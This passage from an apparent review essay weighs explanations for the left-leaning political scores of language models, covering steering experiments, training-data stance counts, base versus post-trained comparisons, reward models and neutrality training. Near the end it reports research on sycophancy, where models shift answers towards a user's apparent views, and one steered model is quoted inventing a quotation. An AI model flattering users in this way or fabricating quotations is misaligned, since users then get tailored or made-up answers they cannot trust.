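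This explanation is convincing for the list-style feature, but that feature accounts for only about a fifth of the assistant's score. Tam attributes the much larger constant to the position of congressional tweets on the partisan scale. Their position can't fully explain the constant, because the average of all tweets must lie between the two party averages, −0.086 and 0.080, and the constant is higher than both. The constant also can't explain the rise from 0.101 to 0.169, because it is the same for the base model. The list-style feature could explain at most about half of that rise.

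Even so, Tam is probably right that the offset isn't a political stance. Nearly all the assistant's scores are positive, including those for prompts about science and everyday life, where a political stance would have little to apply to.

### Pushing the model towards a party

Steering is a more direct test. A researcher adds a chosen direction to a model's internal states while it writes and observes how the text changes. Tam steered both models along single features at layer 18, using 12 prompts and several strengths. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when she steered it along the anti-Biden feature, and a moral imperative when she steered it along a feature for progressive advocacy. The assistant described the programmes neutrally and in similar terms both times.

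From this Tam concludes that post-training cut the connection between partisan directions and text. She adds that the assistant's representations still respond to steering, because its partisan score moves exactly as far as the base model's. But the equal shifts follow from the definition of the score. If a researcher adds a direction d with strength a, the new score is

(h + a d) · w = h · w + a (d · w)

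The added term, a (d · w), doesn't depend on the model's state, so it would be the same if h were a list of random numbers. Tam notes this but still counts the equal shifts as evidence about the model. Measuring the score again in a later layer would show whether the push had carried forward.

Steering can also fail for other reasons. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering worked slightly better than written instructions for personality traits, with average scores of 90.8 and 87.9, but much worse for imitating public figures, with scores of 51.4 and 89.1. The models could produce the imitations when instructed, so the failure of steering didn't mean that the ability was disconnected. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a model's input from features that affect its output. Tam chose her features by the tweets that activated them, which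 tests their response to input. They did change the base model's text, but the assistant may rely on other features when it writes.

Tam's own earlier results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the connection is severed. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, she pushed the same assistant along the whole partisan direction on 150 prompts, and it took sides. A push to the left made it describe Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective". A push to the right made it write "a nightmare for taxpayers" and add a made-up quotation from a Republican congressman. On some prompts, both pushes led to the same conclusion in different styles, but a direction with no connection to the text couldn't have reversed the assistant's answers on others.

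*The Neutral Mask* cites these results as evidence that partisan structure survives and could be reactivated. Tam suspects that a conversation revealing the user's politics could reactivate it, but she did not test this. On that reading, post-training has made the assistant harder to push, which is a weaker claim than that it has severed the connection. The strength of the pushes may explain much of the difference between the two papers. In *The Neutral Mask*, a push along the whole direction moved the partisan score by as much as 12 points, while the two policy features moved it by less than 1.5. Tam included the whole-direction push as a control but shows none of the resulting text, which would be the best evidence on whether the connection is cut.

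The prompt format may also matter. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the assistant called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" even after Tam had removed the partisan direction from its layer-18 states. She suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that it may re-emerge in later layers. Alternatively, the model may be more neutral when it replies as a chatbot than when it continues a sentence. That would fit the idea of a rule of presentation, since the rule would apply only in the setting where the model learned it. Running the same prompts in both formats, without steering, would be an easy test of this explanation.

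### Evidence from other models

No independent group appears to have repeated Tam's comparison on another model, but other work supports parts of her account. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) found ideological signals inside two other small models, from Mistral and DeepSeek. Those signals were strongest in the middle layers, whereas the partisan signal in Llama was clear by the middle layers and rose slightly towards the last one. The idea of a severed connection has less support, because *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shifted the political leaning of post-trained models by changing the output of selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

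The closest parallel is a study of social class, AlDahoul and Zaki's *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), which followed OLMo-2 32B through four stages of training. They asked the model whether claims in social media posts were true and varied the poster's job. Probes could identify the job almost perfectly at every stage, so post-training hadn't removed that information. But a lower-status job nudged the base model towards "true" and the post-trained model towards "false", and this reversal appeared during supervised fine-tuning. The effect was less than one percentage point, but it replicated on 400 new claims with predictions fixed in advance. They also compared their pushes with equally strong pushes in 40 random directions, a comparison Tam doesn't report.

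After post-training, that model still had the information, and the information still affected its answer, but in a different way. The result also depended on the developer's training recipe. Meta's post-training of the larger Llama 3.1 70B did not create suspicion of lower-status posters, but another recipe applied to the same base model did. What Tam found in one Meta model may therefore not hold for models that other companies trained.

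Laubrock offers broader but more mixed support from six model families. In one test, models judged whether statements containing a negation were true. Probes could read the truth from the base models' internal states even where their answers were poor. Post-training improved the answers, but in OLMo 2 it did so partly by changing how the model represented the statement itself. Swapping those states between the base and post-trained versions at one middle layer transferred 82 per cent of the improvement. In a separate experiment, Laubrock added to a model's fine-tuning data 2,000 texts correctly labelled as written by a human or an AI. The model became much better at classifying newspaper articles, while its representation of the texts barely changed. A fairly small number of balanced replies might likewise teach a model a neutral manner.

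Post-training doesn't always produce the narrowing that Tam observed. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found that geopolitical preferences became more spread out after post-training in six of seven model families. That study measured expressed preferences rather than internal states, so both results can be correct.

Llama 3.1 8B is also old and small by current standards. Meta post-trained it without reinforcement learning, which, as Tam notes, developers now use to train reasoning models. Outside researchers cannot repeat her experiments on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because the companies don't release the parameters.

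### From balanced text to a left-leaning score

Tam also suggests that models score left of centre in other studies because forced-choice tests rule out the balanced reply, so the models fall back on default answers that the tests happen to count as left-wing. This is a conjecture, because she didn't give either version of Llama a questionnaire. It is plausible, though, and researchers can test it by comparing the same model's answers with and without a neutral option.

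The conjecture doesn't explain why the answers lean left. If post-training had added only a balanced manner, removing it should expose the base model's tendencies, but Tam's base model argued for the left on some prompts and for the right on others. Her partisan score doesn't explain the lean either, because the assistant's average is on the Republican side. A rule of presentation could explain why a model stops sounding balanced when a test forbids balance, but something else must make its answers lean left. One candidate is the base model's training text.

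## The view that the lean comes from the training data

If more of a base model's training documents take left-wing positions than right-wing ones, left-wing continuations should become more probable, and the model would lean left before post-training began.

A modest imbalance in the training data can produce a strong measured lean, depending on how researchers score the answers. Suppose that on every issue in a survey, 64 per cent of the documents that take a side take the left-wing one, and that a model's answers match this proportion. If a researcher samples the model many times, its answers average −0.28 on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If the researcher records only the most probable option, as Sakhawat and colleagues did for base models, the score is −1, the strongest possible left-wing lean.

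In an early experiment that supports this view, Feng, Park and colleagues further trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news articles and Reddit posts that leaned left, right or neither way (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023). The models' scores on the Political Compass Test generally moved in the direction of the text. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on a scale from −10 to 10. Most shifts were much smaller, and training on more text or for longer didn't push the scores to the extremes.

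The experiment shows that training on political text can change a model's answers. But Feng and colleagues did this extra training on existing models, and they could only guess how the original training data had affected those models. They suggested, for instance, that RoBERTa and related models scored as more socially conservative than the GPT models because they had been trained more on books and less on the modern web.

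### What the training documents contain

Ceron and colleagues examined the released training data of Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B. They chose models with separate datasets for pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, so that shared documents couldn't explain similar results. For Olmo 3, they also examined the supervised fine-tuning and preference training datasets. They excluded code and mathematics and analysed about 1.4 million English documents in total.

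Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If one model labelled a document left- or right-leaning and the other labelled it neutral, the document counted as leaning. If they gave it opposite leanings, Gemma's label took precedence. The neutral category covers about 95 per cent of the pretraining documents because it includes everything non-political.

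| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Fine-tuning set | Olmo 3, example dialogues | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
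| Preference set | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. Classification errors probably don't explain this. On 2,923 news articles that human annotators labelled, the two models together found 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

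A second check is less informative than it looks. In the three datasets that record web addresses, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 heavily visited American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80 and 86 per cent of these documents. But 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79 per cent, count as left-leaning, so the result would have been nearly the same if every outlet had contributed equally. The skew may simply reflect which news sites are popular. Ceron and colleagues also call this estimate classifier-free, although they counted only documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right.

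### Comparing the documents with the models' answers

To compare data and models issue by issue, Ceron and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. If S documents support a policy and O documents oppose it, the dataset's stance is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported expanded environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a score of 0.59 when the difference is divided by the total. On restrictive migration policy, 234 documents were in support and 280 were opposed, a score of −0.09.

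The models' stances, on the same scale, come from their answers to the 239 voting-advice statements described earlier. Stances in both the data and the models' answers usually favoured social welfare, an open foreign policy, environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economics, spending restraint and limits on migration. Stances on law and order were weak. The main exception was Pythia, whose answers slightly favoured restrictive migration policy.

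| Model | Dataset | Correlation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning set | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after preference training | Preference set | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 final version | Preference set | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
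| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88. The first two rows matter most for the data view, because the Olmo 3 base model's answers already pointed in the same direction as its training documents and the later versions' answers. Nothing in post-training, including a trained neutrality norm, can have produced that pattern.

The average is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because five of the seven pairs come from Olmo 3, and two of those use the same preference set. Pythia's correlation isn't statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers. The interval for that correlation includes both no relationship and a very strong one.

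### Would other left-leaning text match as well?

Each correlation uses only eight points, one per policy issue, and the way the issues are worded makes a high value easy to reach. Support is the left-wing position on four of the issues and the right-wing position on the other four. A dataset and a model that both lean left throughout will therefore both have positive stances on the first four and negative stances on the rest, whatever caused the model's lean.

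Based on RefinedWeb's published counts, a hypothetical model that took the left-wing side on all eight issues with equal firmness would correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.91. Falcon2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, correlates with it at 0.88. The correlations are therefore good evidence that the data and the models lean the same way, but they hardly show that a model learns its position on each issue from its own training documents.

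Law and order is a small test of that closer match, with mixed results. Most of the datasets and most of the models have only a weak stance on it. However, the preference set has a clearer stance than most of the other datasets, while the Olmo 3 version trained on it has a weak one. Pythia has a clearer stance than the other models, although the Pile, which it was trained on, has a stance as weak as those of the other pretraining sets.

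The pretraining datasets also resemble one another. Their stances correlate at 0.93 or more in every pair, and at 0.96 on average, even though their developers filtered them differently. A model would consequently match data it had never seen. Dolma 3 correlates at 0.92 with the Olmo 3 base model and at 0.956 with RefinedWeb, and these two values set a lower limit on the correlation between Olmo 3 and RefinedWeb:

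0.92 × 0.956 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.956²)) ≈ 0.76

Olmo 3 must therefore correlate at 0.76 or more with a dataset it wasn't trained on. This doesn't refute the data view. If large collections of English web text all lean in much the same way, that would help explain why models from different companies lean alike. But the correlation means the study can't separate the influence of a model's own dataset from anything else that pushes models to the left. Ceron and colleagues call the correlations "associative rather than causal".

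A test with more questions supports the data view more firmly. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used 32 questions about US Supreme Court cases, such as whether states may prohibit in-person religious gatherings during a pandemic. At least 1,500 Americans had answered each question in an earlier survey. The researchers searched five pretraining datasets for documents about each case and used Llama 3 70B to rate how far each document supported the Court's decision. They compared these ratings with the answers of eight post-trained models.

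Two versions of OLMo, an ancestor of Olmo 3, correlated with their own pretraining data at 0.57 and 0.63. These values are lower than those of Ceron and colleagues, but they are based on four times as many points. A general left-wing lean alone can't explain them, because it would have made the models match the survey's Democrats about as well as the documents, and both versions were significantly closer to the documents.

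Still, the correlation wasn't specific to each model's own training data. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with the same three datasets, including GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI keeps secret. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, showed no significant correlation with the datasets its developers document, possibly because it was also trained on text in other languages. Xu and colleagues' results are best read as showing that models reflect positions common in English web text, not just a general preference for the left.

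Both studies share a weakness: they used language models to judge the documents. If a judge tends to classify ambiguous documents in line with its own usual answers, the documents will look more like the answers of similar models. The judges agreed reasonably well with human annotators, so this bias probably doesn't account for the whole match between documents and models, but it could inflate it.

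### Experiments that change the text

The most direct way to show that training text causes a lean is to change the text and ask the model the same questions again. The best recent example concerns attitudes to a government rather than a left-right lean. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found text scripted or curated by the Chinese state in training datasets. When they further pretrained an open-weight model on such text, its answers about China's political institutions and leaders became more positive.

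In audits of commercial models, Waight and colleagues also found that questions in Chinese drew more positive answers than the same questions in English. Together with Feng's experiment, this is strong evidence that political content in pretraining can shift political answers. We can't tell from these studies how much of the usual left-wing score it explains, because nobody in them trained a large model from scratch on politically balanced text.

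Fine-tuning experiments complicate this view. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small post-trained models separately on each of eight datasets. Four datasets were heavily political, including labelled news articles and political question-and-answer sessions. The other four were neutral controls, including film reviews, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers. Each political dataset had a neutral counterpart for the same kind of task. With four models and four datasets of each type, the study made 16 comparisons per type between a fine-tuned model and its original.

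Neutral text changed the social score significantly in 15 of the 16 cases, and political text did so in 13. Each changed the economic score significantly in 11. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the text made no difference to the shifts, and point out that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae.

That conclusion holds for how often the scores moved, but not for how far or in which direction. Gemma's social score moved by about 0.35 points after training on film reviews and by 2.0 after training on news articles. Llama 3's moved by 0.77 points one way after training on general conversations and by 1.48 points the other way after training on political ones. In most direct comparisons, the models trained on neutral text differed significantly from those trained on political text.

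The experiment also wasn't designed to test whether models follow the lean of their text. The labelled news articles, for example, came from the left, the right and the centre, so there was no reason to expect them to push a model in a particular direction. The experiment does show that a changed score on the Political Compass Test needn't have a political cause. Fine-tuning on mathematics might make a model more or less inclined to agree with any statement, and on this test a tendency to agree alone produces a small lean. Feng's results are less open to this objection because left-leaning and right-leaning text generally moved the scores in opposite directions.

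### Post-training sets are data too

The supervised fine-tuning dataset is the most lopsided in Ceron's study, with more than six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Its share of left-leaning documents is about 40 per cent lower than Dolma 3's, but its share of right-leaning documents is 83 per cent lower. Its stances are also significantly stronger than those in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues.

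Some of this skew may come from examples that developers wouldn't think of as political. Several common topics in the fine-tuning set's left- and right-leaning documents have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "inclusive" and "respectful". These topics seem to come from dialogues in which the assistant declines to demean a group of people. If so, training a model to be polite about minorities would count as support for a liberal society and could shift its answers to related survey questions. Ceron and colleagues don't test this explanation.

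If supervised fine-tuning makes a model lean left, the lean comes from both "the data" and "training", because supervised fine-tuning is training on data. Asking which of the two is responsible is therefore misleading. It is more useful to distinguish between text that developers collect in bulk from the web and the much smaller sets of replies that they choose to shape an assistant. With preference data, one can learn little about the effect by counting left-leaning replies without also knowing which reply in each pair the developer preferred.

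Ceron and colleagues argue that pretraining had already established the match between data and answers, because the correlation rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after fine-tuning. With eight issues, a difference that small could easily be chance. More importantly, the correlation would be the same if every stance of the base model were a tenth as strong. Post-training could therefore have turned a faint lean into a firm one while barely changing the correlation, and Olmo 3's stances did differ in strength between versions.

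Olmo 3 is also the only model in the study for which researchers could examine every stage of training. Its predecessor, OLMo 2, shows a similar pattern, with 2,863 left-leaning documents and 242 right-leaning ones in the sample from its fine-tuning set. But the same institute developed both models, so the similarity doesn't show what happens when other developers choose the examples.

Web text probably pushes base models somewhat to the left, at least on the European policy statements that Ceron and colleagues used. The evidence doesn't show that this push is large enough to produce the scores of finished chatbots, and some base models score near the centre on American opinion polls.

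## The view that post-training creates the lean

Several studies have given the same political questions to a base model and to the assistant that developers made from it. The base model usually scores near the centre and the assistant scores to its left. Both versions learned from the same web documents, so people who hold this view attribute the difference to post-training.

People who think post-training creates the lean can accept that web text leans left. A base model imitates many kinds of writers, including conservatives, and a modest surplus of left-leaning documents may have little effect on its answers to American opinion polls. On this view, post-training replaces that mixture of writers with a single assistant, whose answers are mostly left of centre.

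### The first comparisons

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. They recorded the probability each model gave every listed answer and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their score is one minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance described earlier, so a perfect match with a group scores 1.

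| OpenAI model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| davinci (base) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 |

The base model matched liberals only 0.001 better than conservatives. This gap widened with each later version and reached 0.038 in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback. Yet text-davinci-003 matched all three groups, including liberals, less well than the base model did, and it matched conservatives worst. The match worsened because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of the probability on one answer, whereas people in each group disagree with one another.

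The pattern had exceptions even then. Like the base models, AI21's post-trained model was closest to moderates, and OpenAI's two latest models matched conservatives best on religion. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had tested models with contentious statements written by other language models (*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*). According to Santurkar and colleagues' summary of that work, models trained on human feedback often took left-leaning positions, for example on gun rights.

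### Three model families on the same survey

Aldahoul and colleagues made the clearest recent comparison by giving their Cooperative Election Study questions to both versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each version answered the survey five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" first. The researchers then used the most frequent answer to each question to place the model on the same scale as the human respondents.

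| Model | Base, 2022 questions | Post-trained, 2022 questions | Shift left, 2022 | Shift left, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | about +0.6 | about −2.75 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | about +0.1 | about −2.75 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.73 | about −2.75 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The base scores for Qwen and Falcon are approximate because they come from subtracting the published shifts. Strong Democrats average −3.06 on the 2022 questions. After post-training, three models scored close to that figure, although two had started near the centre and one well to the left. On the 2024 questions, the post-trained models scored between −1.84 and −2.66, compared with −2.53 for strong Democrats.

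Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduced or substantially amplified the lean. They also claim, more strongly, that instruction tuning, "not pretraining", produces it. The stronger claim fits Qwen and Falcon, but Llama's base model was already more than halfway from zero to strong Democrats on the 2022 questions. It was nearer the centre on the 2024 questions, so how much of the lean one attributes to pretraining depends partly on the survey questions.

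The scores for Qwen and Falcon are based on the models' most frequent answers, so they wouldn't have changed if post-training had only made the models surer of answers they already favoured. Both models must have switched sides on a good many questions. Post-training may have only strengthened a faint lean in Olmo 3, but that can't explain the results for Qwen and Falcon.

### Other surveys and other kinds of text

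A survey that accepts only "Support" or "Oppose" might produce the shift by itself. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, reduced this risk by collecting mostly free-text answers. They used 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, an academic questionnaire with documented methods. They presented each statement in its original wording, in a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political meaning, and asked about each version in ten ways. Three runs on each of 11 models gave 88,110 responses, which a classifier sorted into agreement, disagreement, neutral answers and unrelated text.

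For left-wing statements, they subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement, and they did the same for right-wing statements. The overall score is

(right-wing result − left-wing result) / 2

If a model agrees with 60 per cent of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 per cent, its left-wing result is 0.4. If it agrees with 30 per cent of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50 per cent, its right-wing result is −0.2. Its overall score is −0.3, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores zero, so a general tendency to agree can't produce a lean here, although it can on the ordinary Political Compass Test.

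The base models scored around zero overall, and the post-trained versions scored to their left in all three open families (Llama, Falcon and Mistral). No model was clearly on the right, and even the most left-leaning ones were only about halfway to the extreme. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly left, but GPT-4, which is also post-trained, scored close to the centre, so post-training doesn't always leave a model far to the left. The study didn't include OpenAI's base models, so it can't show whether post-training moved GPT-4 at all.

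The measurement of the base models is the weak point. One Llama base model scored as moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt said "Please respond". Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of all responses because the classifier's confidence was too low, and they report large uncertainty for the base models.

Rozado (2025) found a similar gap in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, using more varied methods. He gave the Political Compass Test and two other online quizzes ten times each to six base models and 20 conversational ones. He also compared the models' wording with speeches in Congress, classified their policy recommendations, and measured how favourably they wrote about 290 public figures. Base models scored close to the centre on the quizzes. By the other three methods they leaned mildly left, but less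 than the conversational models did.

This makes it harder to say that post-training creates the lean from nothing. It also shows why a base model can score near zero on a quiz even if the text it writes isn't politically balanced. Rozado suggests that post-training may intensify a mild initial lean, but he adds that the gap between base and post-trained models could be an artefact. Base models often write incoherent text or ignore the question, which pulls their measured lean towards zero. Post-training might then be politically neutral and only make an existing lean easier to measure.

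One part of Rozado's study doesn't depend on base models. He included two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which had extra training on politically skewed text, and each scored on the intended side of the quizzes. Later training can therefore move a model in either direction, so proponents of this view need to explain why ordinary post-training tends to move models left.

### The people who rate the answers

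If the raters who compare replies for preference training are mostly liberal and choose the ones they agree with, the model learns to write more liberal replies. Santurkar and colleagues found some circumstantial support for this. The opinions of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and affluent Americans. The raters OpenAI described in a 2022 paper typically had college degrees, and many were young.

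The match between raters and models is loose, though. Education and age correlate with political opinions in the United States, so a model that had moved left for some other reason might also resemble young graduates. Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't publish who rates replies for its commercial systems. They also note that almost none of the raters in the 2022 paper were over 65, and that the models matched older Americans poorly. But base models, which no rater had influenced, also matched them poorly.

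Raters could also produce a lean without sharing it. Rozado suggests that they may choose the answers they believe their employer wants. In that case, replacing liberal raters with conservative ones should have little effect on the model, but new instructions from the company should have a large one. If the lean instead comes from the raters' own opinions, the replacement should move the model to the right. Rozado offers the idea about employers as a conjecture, with no experiment that separates the two explanations.

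The second explanation also doesn't fit well with the published guidance, because a rater who has read that the company wants balance on contested questions should choose balanced replies. It would better explain answers to items that raters don't recognise as political, or for which the guidance is vague.

Human raters can't be the whole cause, because developers increasingly use models to do the grading. Anthropic's character training, for instance, uses Claude's own rankings. Opinions that people once trained into a grading model could still pass to the next model, but a survey of current raters wouldn't reveal them. The lean could also come from the example dialogues used in fine-tuning. In the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set that Ceron and colleagues examined, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about six to one.

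### Rewards for truthfulness

A reward model scores an assistant's replies for reinforcement learning. If it gives left-wing statements slightly higher scores, training will push the assistant's text to the left, even if nobody intended this.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for such a tendency in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics, similar in style and length. Three publicly available reward models, which other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, all scored the left-wing statements higher on average.

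They then trained their own reward models to tell true statements from false ones, using Pythia base models in three sizes and four datasets: science questions, claims about Wikipedia entries, questions that tend to draw false answers from models, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-wing statements received the higher average score, and the gap usually grew with model size.

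Political content in the facts doesn't explain this. It made up about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others, and before training, Fulay and colleagues removed what they found. They also checked whether wording could explain it, such as negations that might be more common in both false and right-wing statements. A simple program that looked only at three-word sequences showed a similar pattern for the 4,000 simple facts but not for the other three datasets.

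The topics on which the lean appears make it unlikely that facts favouring the left fully explain it. The table below adds the general preference in Fulay and colleagues' regression to the extra preference for each topic. Negative numbers mean higher scores for left-wing statements. The two columns use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
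| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

If factual accuracy explained the scores, climate change should show one of the strongest effects in the second column. Labour unions show a much stronger effect than climate change, although few disputes about unions can be settled by facts alone. The models may instead have learned from pretraining that certain kinds of political statement tend to appear alongside false claims. In that case, a reward for truth would bring out associations already in the base model, and the lean would be partly due to the web text.

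Truthfulness can't explain all of the lean. On the death penalty, the ordinary reward models favoured the left, while the truth-trained ones favoured the right. Something else in the human preference data must account for the ordinary models' preference on that issue.

GPT-3.5 wrote the statements, and it had one of the stronger left-wing leans in Faulborn and colleagues' study, so it may have phrased the left-wing half of each pair more persuasively. Fulay and colleagues also tested only reward models. They didn't use the reward models to train a chatbot and then survey it, so the size of the effect on poll answers is unknown.

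### Kindness and harm avoidance

Training an assistant not to demean people might also shift its survey answers, because many survey items concern migrants, prisoners or the poor, and the gentler-sounding answer is often the left-wing one. This possibility already came up with the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set.

The direct evidence is limited. One of the three ordinary reward models, trained on a dataset that Anthropic built to teach helpfulness and harmlessness, leaned left. But its training mixed the two aims, and Fulay and colleagues say that such datasets make it hard to tell which aim causes a shift.

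The results by topic only partly support the idea. A norm of kindness could explain the large effect for animal rights. It should also produce large effects for immigration and the death penalty, but those are among the smaller effects in the first column. The effect for infrastructure, which has little to do with kindness, is larger than either, at −1.08. Many of the differences between topics are within the margin of error, but the gap between climate change and immigration is too large to dismiss. Harm avoidance might still matter for questions about particular groups of people, but it looks like a poor explanation for a lean that extends to energy and public works.

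A reasonable test would be to train the same base model once on helpfulness data alone and once with harmlessness data added, then compare the two models' survey answers item by item. Published before-and-after comparisons usually treat post-training as one step, so they can clearly show a shift in answers but provide little evidence about its cause.

### Why training for neutrality might not stop the shift

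Post-training can move poll answers away from the centre even when developers want balance. The simplest explanation is that neutrality is a small part of post-training. The other parts may move answers left by more than the neutrality norm moves them back, in which case the same models would lean further left without the norm.

The norm may also mainly affect how often a model takes a side. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three models on political positions and found that the share of neutral answers rose after post-training in all three, from 3.1 to 22.1 per cent for Gemma, from zero to 11.4 per cent for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 per cent for Qwen. The study suggests that developers' efforts at neutrality may be responsible. Most answers still weren't neutral, though, and those could lean left.

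A strict questionnaire can completely hide the increase in neutral answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that post-trained models rarely chose the option to refuse, in some cases only 1 to 2 per cent of the time, although developers encouraged them not to take a stance on contentious issues. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, a model that answers "Support" is playing a voter at the user's request, which developers' guidance generally allows.

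Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether the role was responsible for the lean. When they removed the role, the answers of 33 post-trained models still agreed well with the originals, and the average kappa was about 0.7 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When they asked the models to answer "as an LLM", several refused to take a position, but the average kappa stayed above 0.6 among those that still answered most questions. The neutrality norm thus seems to affect whether some models answer, but the answers they still give change little. This fits the rule of presentation that Tam describes, but it does not explain the direction of the answers.

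Training for balance could even move a model left if the developer misjudges where the middle is. Suppose a grader rewards replies halfway between a sample left-wing reply and a sample right-wing one. If the left-wing sample is extreme and the right-wing sample is mild, the midpoint is left of centre, and the model would learn to treat it as balanced. The opposite mismatch would move the model right.

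### An attempt to train for balance alone

None of these studies post-trains the same base model with and without a neutrality norm and compares the two versions' poll answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They added training for political balance to Qwen3-14B, an existing assistant, using reinforcement learning with about 500 prompts for each of two aims. One reward was highest for replies midway between a left-wing and a right-wing sample, and the other for substantive help with a request from either side.

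The training raised the model's score on Anthropic's paired-prompt test of even-handedness from 82 to 98 per cent. Phan and colleagues then had the model choose between American policy proposals and placed its choices on a scale with US politicians. They write that its preferences became more centrist, but they also write, in the caption to their chart, that it stayed within the same range as the original model. The change was therefore probably small, and nothing they report suggests a move to the left.

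This is only weak evidence against the idea that a neutrality objective creates the lean. Qwen3-14B had already gone through ordinary post-training, so any lean from that stage was present from the start. The rewards also differed from the neutrality norm. They gave little credit for noncommittal answers, because Phan and colleagues wanted equally useful answers to both sides, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic want a model to keep its own opinion out of contested questions. Phan and colleagues also measured political preferences by having the model choose between pairs of proposals, a format in which it can't decline.

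A developer could run the missing comparison fairly cheaply by post-training a small open base model twice, the second time without the political-balance examples and rewards. Both assistants would then take the same survey, with and without a neutral option. If neutrality training causes the leftward shift, the assistant that received it should score further left than the other. If the shift has other causes and neutrality training only restrains it, that assistant should score nearer the centre or decline to answer more often.

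## The view that models give the answer they think is expected

On the fourth view, a model's answers to a political survey depend partly on who seems to be asking and which answers seem acceptable, so a different questioner could get a different political profile from the same model.

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* when it shifts its answers towards what the user seems to believe. Preference training may encourage this, because people who compare replies tend to prefer the ones that agree with them. Most political questionnaires tell the model nothing about the user, but their wording and lettered options are clues to who is asking. The *inferred questioner* is the person a model takes to be asking, based on these clues. A model can respond to the clues without making anything like a conscious guess, because the exam questions, opinion polls and family arguments in its training text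 tend to be followed by different kinds of answers.

Models can pick up political clues. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), models guessed users' political views from their earlier conversations, and the users tended to rate the guesses as somewhat or very accurate.

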